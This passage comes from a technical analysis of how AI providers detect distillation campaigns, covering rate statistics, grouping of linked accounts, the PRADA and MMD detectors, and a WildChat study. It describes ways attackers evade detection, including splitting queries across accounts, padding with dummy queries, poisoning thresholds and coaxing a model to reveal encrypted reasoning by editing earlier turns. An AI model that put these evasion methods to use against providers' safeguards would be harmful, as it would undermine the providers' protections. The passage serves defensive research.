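To get back to 100 false alarms a day, the provider would need an hourly false-alarm rate of about 0.004%, or one false alarm per account every 2.7 years. A month of one account's hourly counts is too little data to set a rate below about 0.14%, as the previous section explained. Running several detectors at once, such as a moving average and a test of the gaps between queries, adds more false alarms.

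Some detectors score each request instead of each hour of traffic. If such a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, a customer who sends 1,000 a day will trigger one false alarm a day on average. Axelsson raises a similar problem for missed attacks, since someone has to decide how much data a detector may examine before the lack of an alarm counts as a miss.

### Ways to raise precision

The provider can act only after several high hours in a row, for example three. If a harmless account's high hour has a 30% chance of being followed by another, requiring three would cut the 2,400 false alarms a day to about 216. The rule also delays detection. The average wait rises from 1.1 hours to 3.7 for an attack that exceeds the threshold in 90% of hours, and from 2 hours to 14 for one that exceeds it in half of them. An attacker who works for two hours and then pauses for one would never raise the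 alarm.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes "waiting-time policies" for security alarms in general. These policies are a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive when most are false, and ignoring every alarm, which makes the detector useless.

Another remedy is to combine the alarm with a second signal, such as the account's age. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article for developers, distillation-related abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 accounts are new, including 40 of the 50 hostile ones. Among the new accounts, the detector, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag 36 hostile accounts and about ten harmless ones, for a precision of 78%. If the provider ignored alarms from older accounts, it would miss nine attackers the detector had caught, and attackers would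 have a reason to buy or steal old accounts.

The calculation assumes that new and old customers are equally likely to cause false alarms. But new customers often experiment, which can set off the alarm. If all 100 false alarms came from new accounts, precision would be 26%, lower than with the alarm alone. A second signal helps most when it is unrelated to the reasons honest customers trigger the first.

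The provider can also rank accounts by score and have analysts review, say, the top 100 each day. This keeps the workload constant, but the list will contain 100 accounts even when nobody is attacking. When a new model comes out, hundreds of honest customers may outscore an attacker, who might then rank 300th. A slow attack might never reach the top 100.

Whichever method it uses, the provider can estimate precision by investigating a random sample of alarms. If 12 out of 40 are real attacks, precision is probably between 18% and 45%. This only works if the analysts can tell which alarms are real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false alarms as deeply as correct ones. For a provider, that would mean recording what the harmless customer behind each false alarm was doing.

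### Honest causes of a spike

Benchmark runs can closely resemble extraction. A company whose product uses a model might keep 2,000 test questions and run them all after each change to check that the answers haven't got worse. Five changes in a day would produce 10,000 requests in short bursts, and the company would save every answer. The provider could check whether the same 2,000 questions are repeated, but repetition is only weak evidence of innocence, because a distiller may also send each question several times to collect the best answers.

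Batch jobs can be large but infrequent. If an insurer summarises its claims once a month, a four-week baseline may contain only one earlier run, or none. A product launch may raise traffic permanently. If people are using the new product, its requests will probably follow their waking hours, though a distiller could copy that schedule.

After an outage, many customers' request counts may spike at once. Suppose an account normally sends 100 requests an hour and the service is down for two hours. In the first hour after it returns, the customer's software sends the 200 delayed requests plus the usual 100, tripling the normal count. The provider knows when its service was down, so it can expect these spikes, but if it ignores every alarm in that hour, it will also ignore any caused by attackers.

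A customer who starts using an AI agent can send far more requests without typing any more messages. A developer who types 40 messages a day into a chatbot might instead give a coding agent 40 instructions a day. The TraceLab logs average 8.8 calls per instruction, so at that rate the agent would send about 350 requests a day.

Shared IP addresses can also cause false alarms. If a provider counts requests by IP address, 300 students on a university network could look like one very busy user on the night before a deadline. Counting by login or API key would separate them.

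An alarm can also flag a real attack that the customer did not carry out. In its September report, Anthropic describes attackers who stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An analyst who looked only at the account would have blamed the key's owner.

### The complaints of November 2026

*Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a Hacker News post from November 24, 2026, in which an anonymous poster asked how a company could prove it wasn't distilling Anthropic's models. The poster wrote that Anthropic had accused the company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The company said it didn't train models. It suspected that its automated regression benchmarks, which run every time it changes its AI settings, had triggered the accusation.

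The account is unverified. According to Cornelißen, the poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or reply to any comments, and Anthropic had made no public statement about the case by November 26. Even if the story is true, the company was only guessing that its benchmarks were the cause. Several commenters thought a leaked API key was more likely. Customers often expose keys by accident, such as in public code or inside an app, and the provider then attributes a thief's requests to the customer.

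In the same week, Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, complained that Claude had blocked some of his work on set theory and accused him of distillation. Sweeney said he used a company account for only one or two hours a day. According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic заблокировала работу главы Epic Games в Claude* (2026), only his side is public. If he described his use accurately, the content of his requests is a more likely cause of the block than their number, since one person typing for an hour or two would rarely stand out among API customers.

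Outsiders can't judge from complaints like these how precise Anthropic's alarms are, because an innocent customer may settle the matter privately and a guilty one may complain in public. Cornelißen recommends that companies use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and keep records of what triggered each run. Separate keys would also let the provider learn a baseline for the benchmark key, so that a burst of 2,000 questions from it would look normal.

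### What each response costs an innocent customer

| Response | Cost to an innocent customer | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | almost none, apart from privacy | continue as before |
| Slowing | late batch jobs, perhaps a sluggish product | wait longer or add accounts |
| Identity check | staff time, private documents, possible delay | use false papers or a new account |
| Human review | little, unless the reviewer gets it wrong | continue until the decision |
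| Ban | the product stops working | open another account |

Suppose that acting against an attacker brings a benefit B and acting against an innocent customer does harm C. With a precision of p, the action is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful ban does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the provider should ban automatically only when precision is above 91%. If slowing an attacker does five times as much good as slowing an honest customer does harm, the provider should slow accounts when precision is above 17%. With these values, the provider in the opening example should slow accounts but not ban them when precision is 31%, and only log them when it is 4%.

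Anthropic also uses intermediate measures alongside bans, including usage caps and charges for blocked queries, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the charges began on September 24 and apply to some requests stopped by filters that Anthropic says are wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The charges make repeated attempts expensive, but a customer blocked by mistake would also have to pay.

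The provider can also restrict a risky group of accounts without accusing anyone. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message. Distillers found that they could make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning by editing earlier parts of the conversation. On several models, accounts opened since August 31, 2026 now get an error if they make such edits, and on two newer models every account does.

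Some legitimate software also edits earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic lets developers avoid the error by dropping the old reasoning, but warns that this can make the model produce significantly more tokens. The extra tokens make the software slower and more expensive to run, but this harms an honest developer much less than a ban would.

### Acting at once or reviewing first

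The best reason to act automatically is that the provider can't take back answers an attacker has already collected. On the busiest day of Alibaba's alleged campaign, Claude answered nearly 3 million requests. At that pace, an attacker would collect nearly 3 million more answers during a 24-hour review, but only about 250,000 before a ban two hours in. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

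Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The methods include bans, content filters and restrictions on reasoning, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the reduction came from fast bans.

Reviewing an alarm before banning the account makes sense because a ban can hurt an honest customer much more than an attacker. In February, Anthropic described networks in which a new account replaces each banned one. An operator with 20,000 accounts loses only 0.005% of them to a single ban, while a startup with one account may lose its whole product. Waiting can also help investigators. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of the process from data collection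 to launch. However, MiniMax could keep collecting answers while Anthropic only watched.

A provider can slow flagged accounts automatically and require a person to approve any ban. If it limited those accounts to 60 requests a minute, an honest customer's batch job of 100,000 requests would take 28 hours, but an analyst could lift the limit long before then. Six analysts spending 20 minutes on each alarm could review the opening example's 145 alarms in a day. They could not keep up with the 2,400 false alarms a day that hourly testing would produce, so many honest customers would stay slowed while waiting for review.

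## What if the queries are slow or spread over many accounts?

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts that each send 10 requests a day on average, with counts that follow a Poisson distribution. An attacker controls 100 of these accounts and adds two requests a day to each. The provider could look for the extra requests in one account at a time, in the 100 accounts together or in its total traffic.

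| What the provider counts | Expected requests | Extra requests | Standard deviation | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| The 100 accounts together | 1,000 | 200 | 31.6 | 6.3 |
| All 100,000 accounts | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

An ordinary account sends 12 or more requests on about three days in ten, so the attack doesn't stand out in any one account. It also raises the total number of requests by only 0.02%, which is too little to notice. But requests from the group rise by 6.3 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance.

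Grouping works because the extra requests add up faster than the noise does. If the provider counts G accounts that average m requests each, and K of them belong to the attacker and send e extra, then

rise in standard deviations = K × e / √(G × m)

A group of 1,000 accounts that included all 100 of the attacker's would show a rise of only 2, so the provider has to find a group close to the real one. It can't do this by trial and error, because there are about 10^342 ways to choose 100 accounts out of 100,000.

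Picking the busiest accounts doesn't work either. On a day without any attack, the 100 busiest accounts would send about 2,200 requests, which is 38 standard deviations above the expected 1,000. This excess appears only because the provider chose them for being busy, so it has to choose the group using something other than the counts it will test.

### Waiting for a slow campaign to add up

The provider can also add up an account's requests over many days. An account that sends two extra requests a day is 0.63 × √T standard deviations above its expected total after T days, so it reaches three standard deviations after about 23 days. Watching one account for 100 days gives as much evidence as watching 100 accounts for one day.

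Waiting works less well when the provider has to check every account. After those 23 days, about half of the attacker's 100 accounts would be over the limit, along with roughly 150 harmless ones, so only a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The provider would also need a frozen baseline, because a rolling one would have absorbed most of the increase by then.

Detection takes longer in real traffic because daily counts vary more. If their variance were 60 instead of 10, as in the overdispersed example earlier, a single account would take 135 days to reach three standard deviations. The combined count for the group of 100 would rise by 2.6 standard deviations on the first day and by 6.8 over a week.

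### What can link accounts

Accounts that belong to one campaign often share something besides their purpose. Each kind of link can also have a harmless cause.

| Link | Example from a reported campaign | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | several accounts with the same payment method | a company paying for its staff |
| Network | logins through proxies that banned accounts also used | a university or a popular VPN |
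| Prompt template | the same instruction added to every request | an app with a built-in prompt |
| Timing | accounts that speed up and slow down together | jobs scheduled on the hour |

A shared detail is better evidence that accounts are connected when few accounts have it. If three accounts out of 100,000 use the same bank card, an analyst has three pairs to check, whereas 2,000 accounts on the same VPN make about 2 million pairs, most of which will be unrelated.

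Anthropic attributed the three campaigns it described in February mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It reported timing as a link between accounts only for DeepSeek. Those accounts sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns and shared payment methods, which Anthropic took as a sign of "load balancing" (dividing work among accounts), apparently meant to get more requests through, improve reliability and avoid detection. Anthropic gave no figures for how closely the requests coincided, so we can't tell whether timing would have been enough to link the accounts without the payment records.

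Moonshot's campaign used several types of account, which made it harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic linked the campaign to the company through metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Similar prompts can link accounts even when each prompt looks harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Many honest customers might send such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. According to Anthropic's September publication, Alibaba's alleged campaign added a fixed prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

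Attackers try to remove these links. Alibaba's first pool of accounts allegedly used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. A correct link can also be misleading, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In another case, a single account belonged to a reseller and served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

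Linking only some of the accounts still helps. If the provider in the opening example could link 30 of the 100 hostile accounts, their combined traffic would be 3.5 standard deviations above the expected level. If the provider also included 30 harmless accounts by mistake, the figure would fall to 2.4.

### The joint US advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe campaigns spread across providers as well as accounts. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, allegedly through the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers that hide information about the user. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched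 to another.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the advisory. Several of them concern rate or timing:

- continuous use around the clock, without normal human variation or idle periods
- new subscriptions that rapidly reach their maximum usage
- an unusual ratio of subscription to API usage
- coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts

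The first two can identify individual accounts, but they depend on the attacker using each account heavily. An attacker with a pool of accounts can leave some idle while using others. A team of honest developers in several time zones could also keep a shared account busy around the clock, though the provider's terms may not allow sharing.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers compare their records. If the opening example's 100 accounts were divided equally among four providers, each provider would see a rise of only 3.2 standard deviations in its 25 accounts, even if it knew exactly which ones to count. Their combined records would show a rise of 6.3 standard deviations. Help Net Security reports that the agencies suggest sharing query volumes and timing patterns, which could also show traffic dropping at one provider just as it rose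 at another.

### When one program controls many accounts

Suppose a program sends a request every 86 seconds, or about 1,000 a day, and chooses one of 100 accounts at random each time. The gaps between any one account's requests have a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.995, almost the same as a Poisson process, whose CV is 1. In the merged log of all 100 accounts, every gap is 86 seconds and the CV is 0.

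This is the reverse of the earlier example in which 1,000 customers each sent a request exactly once a minute and their merged traffic looked random. A merged log that is much more regular than a Poisson process therefore suggests that one program controls the accounts. But the provider has to know which accounts to merge, and the pattern disappears if the program waits for answers of varying length or if the accounts also serve other customers.

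Accounts that share a workload also tend to be busy at the same time. If each account averages m requests an hour, and the shared workload has a variance of v relative to its squared mean, the correlation between two accounts' hourly counts is

correlation = m × v / (1 + m × v)

If the workload spends half its hours at half the average rate and the other half at one and a half times the average, v is 0.25. The hourly counts of two accounts that average 10 requests an hour then have a correlation of 0.71. At 10 requests a day, the correlation is only 0.09. Over a week of hourly counts, the correlation between unrelated accounts would typically differ from zero by about 0.08 by chance, so coordination between two accounts this slow is hard to detect.

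Honest accounts share daily and weekly cycles too, so a provider should first divide each query count by the usual count for that hour. Some of the heaviest users in the year-long log called many different models, and Nixon and colleagues think they may be proxy services, model routers or automated applications. Query counts from several accounts behind one such service could rise and fall together for legitimate reasons.

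### CopyCatch and SynchroTrap

Social networks have a similar problem with fake accounts that sell "likes". Two methods developed for that problem find groups of accounts by what they do and when they do it. Khilar considers both methods forerunners of group detection for AI providers.

CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues published in 2013, looks for groups of users who liked the same Facebook pages at about the same times. It starts with a guess at the pages and times, finds users who fit, adjusts the pages and times to suit those users, and repeats. A few friends might like one page on the same evening, but a large group that does this for many pages is much harder to explain as ordinary behavior.

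SynchroTrap, by Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they are of the same kind and happen close together in time. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by the total number of distinct actions. The method then groups similar accounts.

Suppose two accounts each send 10 requests during a ten-hour working day, each in a different minute, and eight of those minutes are the same for both accounts. Between them, the accounts were active in 12 different minutes, so their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. If 100,000 accounts each sent 10 requests at random times, the provider would expect about 1.9 million pairs to share at least three minutes, but would almost never see a pair that shared eight. Three shared minutes are therefore weak evidence that two accounts are coordinated, while eight are much stronger evidence.

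Unrelated scheduled jobs can match this closely, though. If two companies run scripts at the start of every hour, their accounts are active in the same minutes. The methods are also harder to apply to distillation than to fake likes. Someone who buys 1,000 likes for a page needs all 1,000 accounts to act on that page, often within a short time. A distiller usually wants varied questions and answers, and the accounts can ask the questions in any order. A provider could match requests on the model, the prompt template or the network address instead, but these are easier to vary than the page a customer has paid to promote.

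### Fifty accounts among real users

If payment, network and other metadata show no link between accounts, the provider can still compare what the accounts ask. Khilar tested how well this works on WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, treating each anonymised IP address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors using the first 56 weeks of the log, which contain about a million messages from 98,331 addresses, then froze them and tested them once on 17 later, held-out weeks.

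In each test, 50 hostile accounts replaced ordinary ones. Each sent about 33 queries a week, as many as a typical ordinary account, for a total of about 1,640. The main campaign used MetaMathQA, a public dataset of machine-generated maths questions.

This arrangement gives an ordinary rate detector almost nothing to detect. In the development weeks, a monitor that examined accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns, even though it raised false alarms in 5.3% of harmless windows.

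Khilar's group detectors compare topics. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, summarise each account's queries, and measure how the account differs from the previous four weeks' traffic. The most robust detector, called hollowed selection, then calculates the similarity between every pair of accounts a and b:

similarity = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| × |y_b|)

Here y_a is the list of numbers describing how account a differs from normal traffic. The formula compares only the directions of these differences, not their sizes. If an account mixes its maths questions with ordinary ones, its difference from normal gets smaller but still points towards maths. The detector also leaves out each account's similarity to itself, so one person who asks only about chemistry can't dominate the result.

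The table gives results for the 17 later weeks, with thresholds intended to give a 1% false-alarm rate. The topic-volume scan looks for topics that receive unusually many queries. The two-scale test and multi-outlier selection are Khilar's other group detectors.

| Traffic added | Topic-volume scan | Two-scale test | Multi-outlier selection | Hollowed selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
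| Maths dataset | 61% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Half maths dataset, half real users' prompts | 37% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Real users' prompts, weighted towards maths | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 10 accounts | 46% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 3 accounts | 46% | 88% | 93% | 34% |

Counting queries by topic therefore caught much of what counting by account had missed. However, the topic-volume scan's false-alarm rate rose from 1.5% to 11.3% when Khilar included less active accounts and tested each week's whole population. In the same test, hollowed selection kept its false-alarm rate at 0.5% and caught 96% of the half-disguised campaigns.

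These detectors all look for groups of accounts that ask about an unusual subject, whether or not the accounts are extracting the model. So a customer testing a model on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from 10 accounts triggered them as often as a distiller did. In the development weeks, runs of MMLU, a much broader benchmark, triggered the two-scale test only 2 to 7% of the time.

### Ordinary users move together too

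Ordinary users also form groups. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send one template from several accounts. Khilar argues that a provider can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive ordinary group in the same week. Coordination among ordinary accounts varies from week to week. One measure of it was 1.14 times the level expected by chance in the development weeks and 2.22 times in the later weeks.

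It also explains why the thresholds were difficult to set. The thresholds that flagged 12% of harmless weeks instead of 1% came from a fixed set of early development weeks, and later weeks had more extreme individual users and different topics. Khilar also tried building artificial harmless weeks by drawing accounts at random, but this broke up the ordinary groups and made real weeks look suspicious. Using whole past weeks and comparing each with the four weeks before it worked better.

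An attacker can also poison these thresholds. When campaigns grew steadily over the eight weeks before a test, hollowed selection caught 32% of them instead of 98%, and multi-outlier selection caught none instead of 89%. A longer history doesn't solve this, because a 1% threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, and two weeks of high campaign scores are enough to raise it in a 100-week history. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised the two-scale test's detection rate for a growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms.

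### A real provider has far more accounts

The 50 hostile accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in these tests. Among 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that reliably caught campaigns while keeping false alarms near 1% when hostile accounts were 2.5% of the total or less.

As in the opening example, the difficulty was finding the right accounts to score. Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 and set an ideal threshold for the two-scale test using the harmless test data, which a provider couldn't do in practice. The test caught every campaign when 20% of accounts were hostile and none when 0.5% were. It missed the campaigns at 0.5% because the detector selected the wrong accounts, even though the true group of 50 scored above the threshold every time.

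Multi-outlier selection considers up to 20 candidate groups. With an ideal threshold, it found 93 to 100% of undisguised campaigns in these larger populations, but its false-alarm rate was at best 5% with a threshold that a provider could set in practice.

The method worked much better when it was given some of the hostile accounts to start with. When Khilar supplied 30% of them and added the accounts whose queries were most similar, the method recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign. This test also used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so the figure is optimistic. Still, it suggests that a provider could find the first few accounts through payment or network records and most of the rest through query content.

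Several features of the study limit how well its results apply to an AI company. WildChat records people chatting, while distillers often use an API that customers' software also uses. Several people may share an IP address, and one person may use several addresses. The main tests left out accounts with fewer than 10 queries a week, which a patient attacker might use. For the hostile accounts that used real prompts, Khilar combined messages from many people, so these accounts were less focused than a real person's would be.

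The number of test weeks is small as well. In the development weeks, hollowed selection raised no false alarms in 960 harmless windows, but these came from only 24 weeks. Because windows from the same week resemble each other, Khilar estimates that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%. The study didn't test timing features, so we don't know how much the methods of CopyCatch or SynchroTrap would have helped.

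### What a hidden campaign can learn

A campaign that avoids detection may have to give up some of the data it wants. Khilar measured this by training small models on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected. One of them, SmolLM2-360M, solved 3.5% of GSM8K problems before this training. It gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 maths questions, 10.4 from 3,000 and 15.9 from 10,000.

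When ordinary prompts replaced half of the maths questions, the gain from 3,000 queries fell to 7.6 points. The ordinary prompts taught the model almost nothing about maths. A campaign made entirely of real users' prompts, weighted towards maths, escaped every detector but gained only 2.2 points. The best hidden campaign gained 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from the undisguised one. That campaign used maths problems that another model rewrote in the style of real users, but few of the rewrites were convincing. After Khilar weighted them to match real prompts, they were equivalent to only about 151 different questions.

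An attacker avoids this drawback if the student model already has the skill. A different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and did no better with 900, probably because it only needed to learn the answer format. An attacker who spread 100 questions over 50 accounts would send two from each, which no query monitor is likely to notice.

The 42% figure comes from one small student model and one benchmark, with two training runs for each campaign. The student was trained on answers from existing datasets and logs instead of a live model. The hidden campaigns helped it answer between 4 and 18 more of the 400 test problems correctly. Khilar's rewriting model was also small, and a stronger one might imitate users much better.

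### Small differences take longer to detect

If a campaign continues for long enough, the provider can combine evidence from many weeks. With independent weekly scores, the average time needed by the best possible test is about

weeks = ln(1 / α) / D

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and D measures how much evidence an average week provides. D is zero only if the campaign's scores follow exactly the same distribution as harmless ones. For normally distributed scores, it is half the square of the rise in standard deviations. With α at 1%, a campaign that raises the score by one standard deviation takes about nine weeks to detect, and one that raises it by half a standard deviation takes about 37.

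A small but lasting difference can therefore still be detected, but it takes longer. Halving the difference quadruples the wait, which may give the attacker time to finish. The formula also assumes that the provider's description of normal traffic stays accurate throughout.

Khilar compared two rules for raising an alarm from the weekly scores. The first raised an alarm as soon as one week's score was high. It caught the undisguised campaign in the first week, when the student had gained 8.8 points, but on the later weeks it raised a false alarm in a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign. The second rule accumulated evidence across weeks and kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With the two-scale test, it took three weeks to catch the same campaign, by which time the student had gained 12.7 points.

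In the development data, the second rule took 15 weeks to detect the half-disguised campaign, and the student had gained 15.5 points by then. In the later data, the two-scale test usually raised no alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar didn't measure how long the second rule would take to detect hollowed selection, although that rule is the detector most likely to do better.

The same mathematics limits how much an attacker can collect unnoticed. About 1.5% of WildChat queries resembled the maths questions, so 12 weeks of ordinary queries at the campaign's volume would contain about 291 such queries. Khilar calculates that the attacker could add only about 51 more before an ideal monitor that knew which accounts to watch detected the difference. This allowance grows with the square root of the total number of queries, so the attacker would have to send four times as many queries to double it.

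### Relayed requests

A company that already has users can relay their prompts instead of inventing realistic ones. Moonshot allegedly did this at about six requests per account per day, as described earlier. If a group of relaying accounts behaves exactly like a group of ordinary customers, any test that flags the relaying accounts will also flag the customers.

Khilar expresses this as a limit. If an equivalent harmless group appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

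detection rate ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and a similar harmless group appears in half of all weeks, no test based on queries could catch more than 2% of such campaigns. If similar groups appeared in only 5% of weeks, the limit would be 20%.

Real relays may not match ordinary customers so exactly. A relay might mix several people's conversations in one account, or forward only some requests. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode. That could make its accounts unusually focused on programming, although many honest accounts are too. Khilar didn't simulate relays, so it's still unknown how often a provider could tell them from ordinary customers.

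### Testing whether work moves between accounts

A provider can also create its own timing signal. Khilar proposes slowing a suspected group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether other accounts get busier in those weeks. If they do, the two groups probably share work. An attacker can't prepare for the schedule because the provider draws it at random, and the test doesn't need an accurate baseline. Twelve weeks allow 4,094 schedules with at least one slow week and one normal week, and the provider can check whether the real schedule fits the changes in traffic better than nearly all the others.

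In simulations where the suspected group held about half of the hostile accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to the remaining accounts. Campaigns that dropped the work instead lost 40% of their throughput. But harmless teams that shared a queue of tasks triggered the test in 82 to 98% of runs. Slowing the suspects would also affect about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign found. In addition, 12 weeks is a long time to let a distiller keep working.

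## What does timing add to the content of the queries?

Two accounts might each send 3,000 requests in one night, one every ten seconds. The first asks for worked solutions to 3,000 different maths problems, and the second asks whether each of 3,000 customer reviews is positive or negative. Their request times are identical, so the number of requests and the gaps between them cannot distinguish the accounts, but anyone who reads the requests sees the difference immediately.

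Changing the timing of queries also doesn't change their content. If the first account spreads its 3,000 maths problems over 100 days, it sends only 30 a day, which few rate detectors would flag, but the problems are still the same.

### PRADA and the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) described PRADA, an early detector that uses the content of queries to look for people copying image classifiers. An attacker with few real pictures often makes more by altering the ones they have, so PRADA measures how much each new picture differs from the account's earlier ones.

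1. The classifier labels the new picture as usual, for example as a handwritten 7.
2. PRADA compares the picture with the 7s it has stored from the same account and records the smallest distance. For images, this is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.
3. If the distance is above a cutoff, PRADA stores the new picture too. The cutoff is about one standard deviation below the average distance among the stored pictures, so PRADA doesn't keep near-duplicates.
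4. Once the account has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA removes any that are over three standard deviations from the mean.
5. It then tests whether the remaining distances follow a normal distribution, and raises an alarm if they fit too poorly.

The last step uses the Shapiro-Wilk test. If x₍₁₎ is the smallest distance, x₍₂₎ the next smallest and so on, the test calculates

W = (Σ aᵢ × x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − mean)²

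The constants aᵢ come from the expected values of a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit that distribution well.

Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest customers' pictures to do the same. One common attack changes every pixel in a picture by a fixed amount, such as a tenth of the scale from black to white. For a picture with 28 × 28 pixels, the altered copy is then 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, whatever the picture shows, unless some pixels reach the end of the scale. Many distances of 2.8 form a spike that a normal distribution wouldn't have.

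PRADA uses the order of the queries but not their times. It would give 200 pictures the same score whether they were sent in 20 seconds or over a year.

Juuti and colleagues tested the detector on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. On the digits, it caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from real pictures to altered ones at query 100. A third attack began with random images and took 5,560 queries to detect. Simulated customers who sent digits or random noise triggered no false alarms.

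PRADA had more trouble with traffic signs. With a threshold that gave no false alarms, it missed an attack that altered pictures by a large step, because the distances between the attack's queries looked natural. A stricter threshold caught this attack after 440 queries but caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car, which sent 30 pictures of each sign as it approached. Those pictures were close to each other and far from those of the next sign, so the car's distances weren't normally distributed even though it was an honest customer.

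### Ways around PRADA

An attacker can add dummy queries that fill out the distribution of distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that hiding one attack of 1,600 queries on the digit classifier would take at least 14,274 dummies. Across all the attacks they examined, the dummies numbered three to ten times the original queries. Suitable pictures were also difficult to produce, and several simple methods failed.

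Timing complements content here because the dummy queries that defeat the content detector also make the attack easier to detect by its rate. They increase the attack from 1,600 queries to 15,874. If the provider caps each account at 100 queries a day, the attack takes 159 days instead of 16, unless the attacker uses more accounts.

An attacker can also defeat PRADA by using more accounts. If 16 accounts split the 1,600 queries, each account sends only 100, and PRADA never has enough distances to run its test.

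PRADA has done badly on text. When *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* applied the original method to language model queries, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers', so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. The attackers in these tests mostly sent natural sentences or questions rather than slightly altered copies of earlier queries, which probably explains much of the failure.

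The same study adapted PRADA to compare its score with the scores of ordinary text traffic. This change cut false alarms to 7.3%, and the adapted version caught 77.8% of pure attack traffic. It worked much better when it raised an alarm for both unusually high and unusually low scores, because some attackers' queries looked more regular than honest users' queries and others looked less regular.

A successor called SEAT trains a network to recognise similar pictures and flags accounts that send too many similar pairs. In its original tests on images, it wrongly flagged under 0.05% of harmless accounts and forced attackers to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts. In tests on text, it flagged 14.3% of harmless users and only 15.0% of attackers.

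### Comparing a whole window of queries

The study's own detector measures how far a group of queries differs from ordinary traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Like the group detectors tested on WildChat, it first converts each query into a list of numbers, using a small language model. It then calculates the similarity of any two queries, which is 1 if their lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a window of new queries and a reference set of ordinary ones, the squared discrepancy is

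MMD² = S(new, new) + S(reference, reference) − 2 × S(new, reference)

where S is the average similarity over all pairs. If the new queries are ordinary, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. Suppose instead that they are all maths problems, with an average similarity of 0.8 to each other, while the reference queries average 0.3 among themselves and 0.25 with the maths problems. The result is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6.

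To set the threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of ordinary windows and took the 95th percentile of the results. They compared each new window with 20 reference sets and averaged the scores, which removed most of the false alarms that a 95th-percentile threshold would normally cause. The false-alarm rate was 5.3% with one reference set and about 1% or less with five or more.

The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* doesn't use timing. Each window contains a fixed number of queries, usually 1,500, however long they took to arrive, and shuffling the queries within a window wouldn't change its score. The paper suggests adding timestamps, account details and rate limits in future work.

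The tests used 14 pairs of attacks and ordinary tasks. In one pair, for example, the attacker asked generated medical questions, and the ordinary queries were medical questions that people had asked ChatGPT. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary windows. These are its detection rates when attack queries made up different shares of the window:

| Attack queries in the window | Detection rate |
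|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
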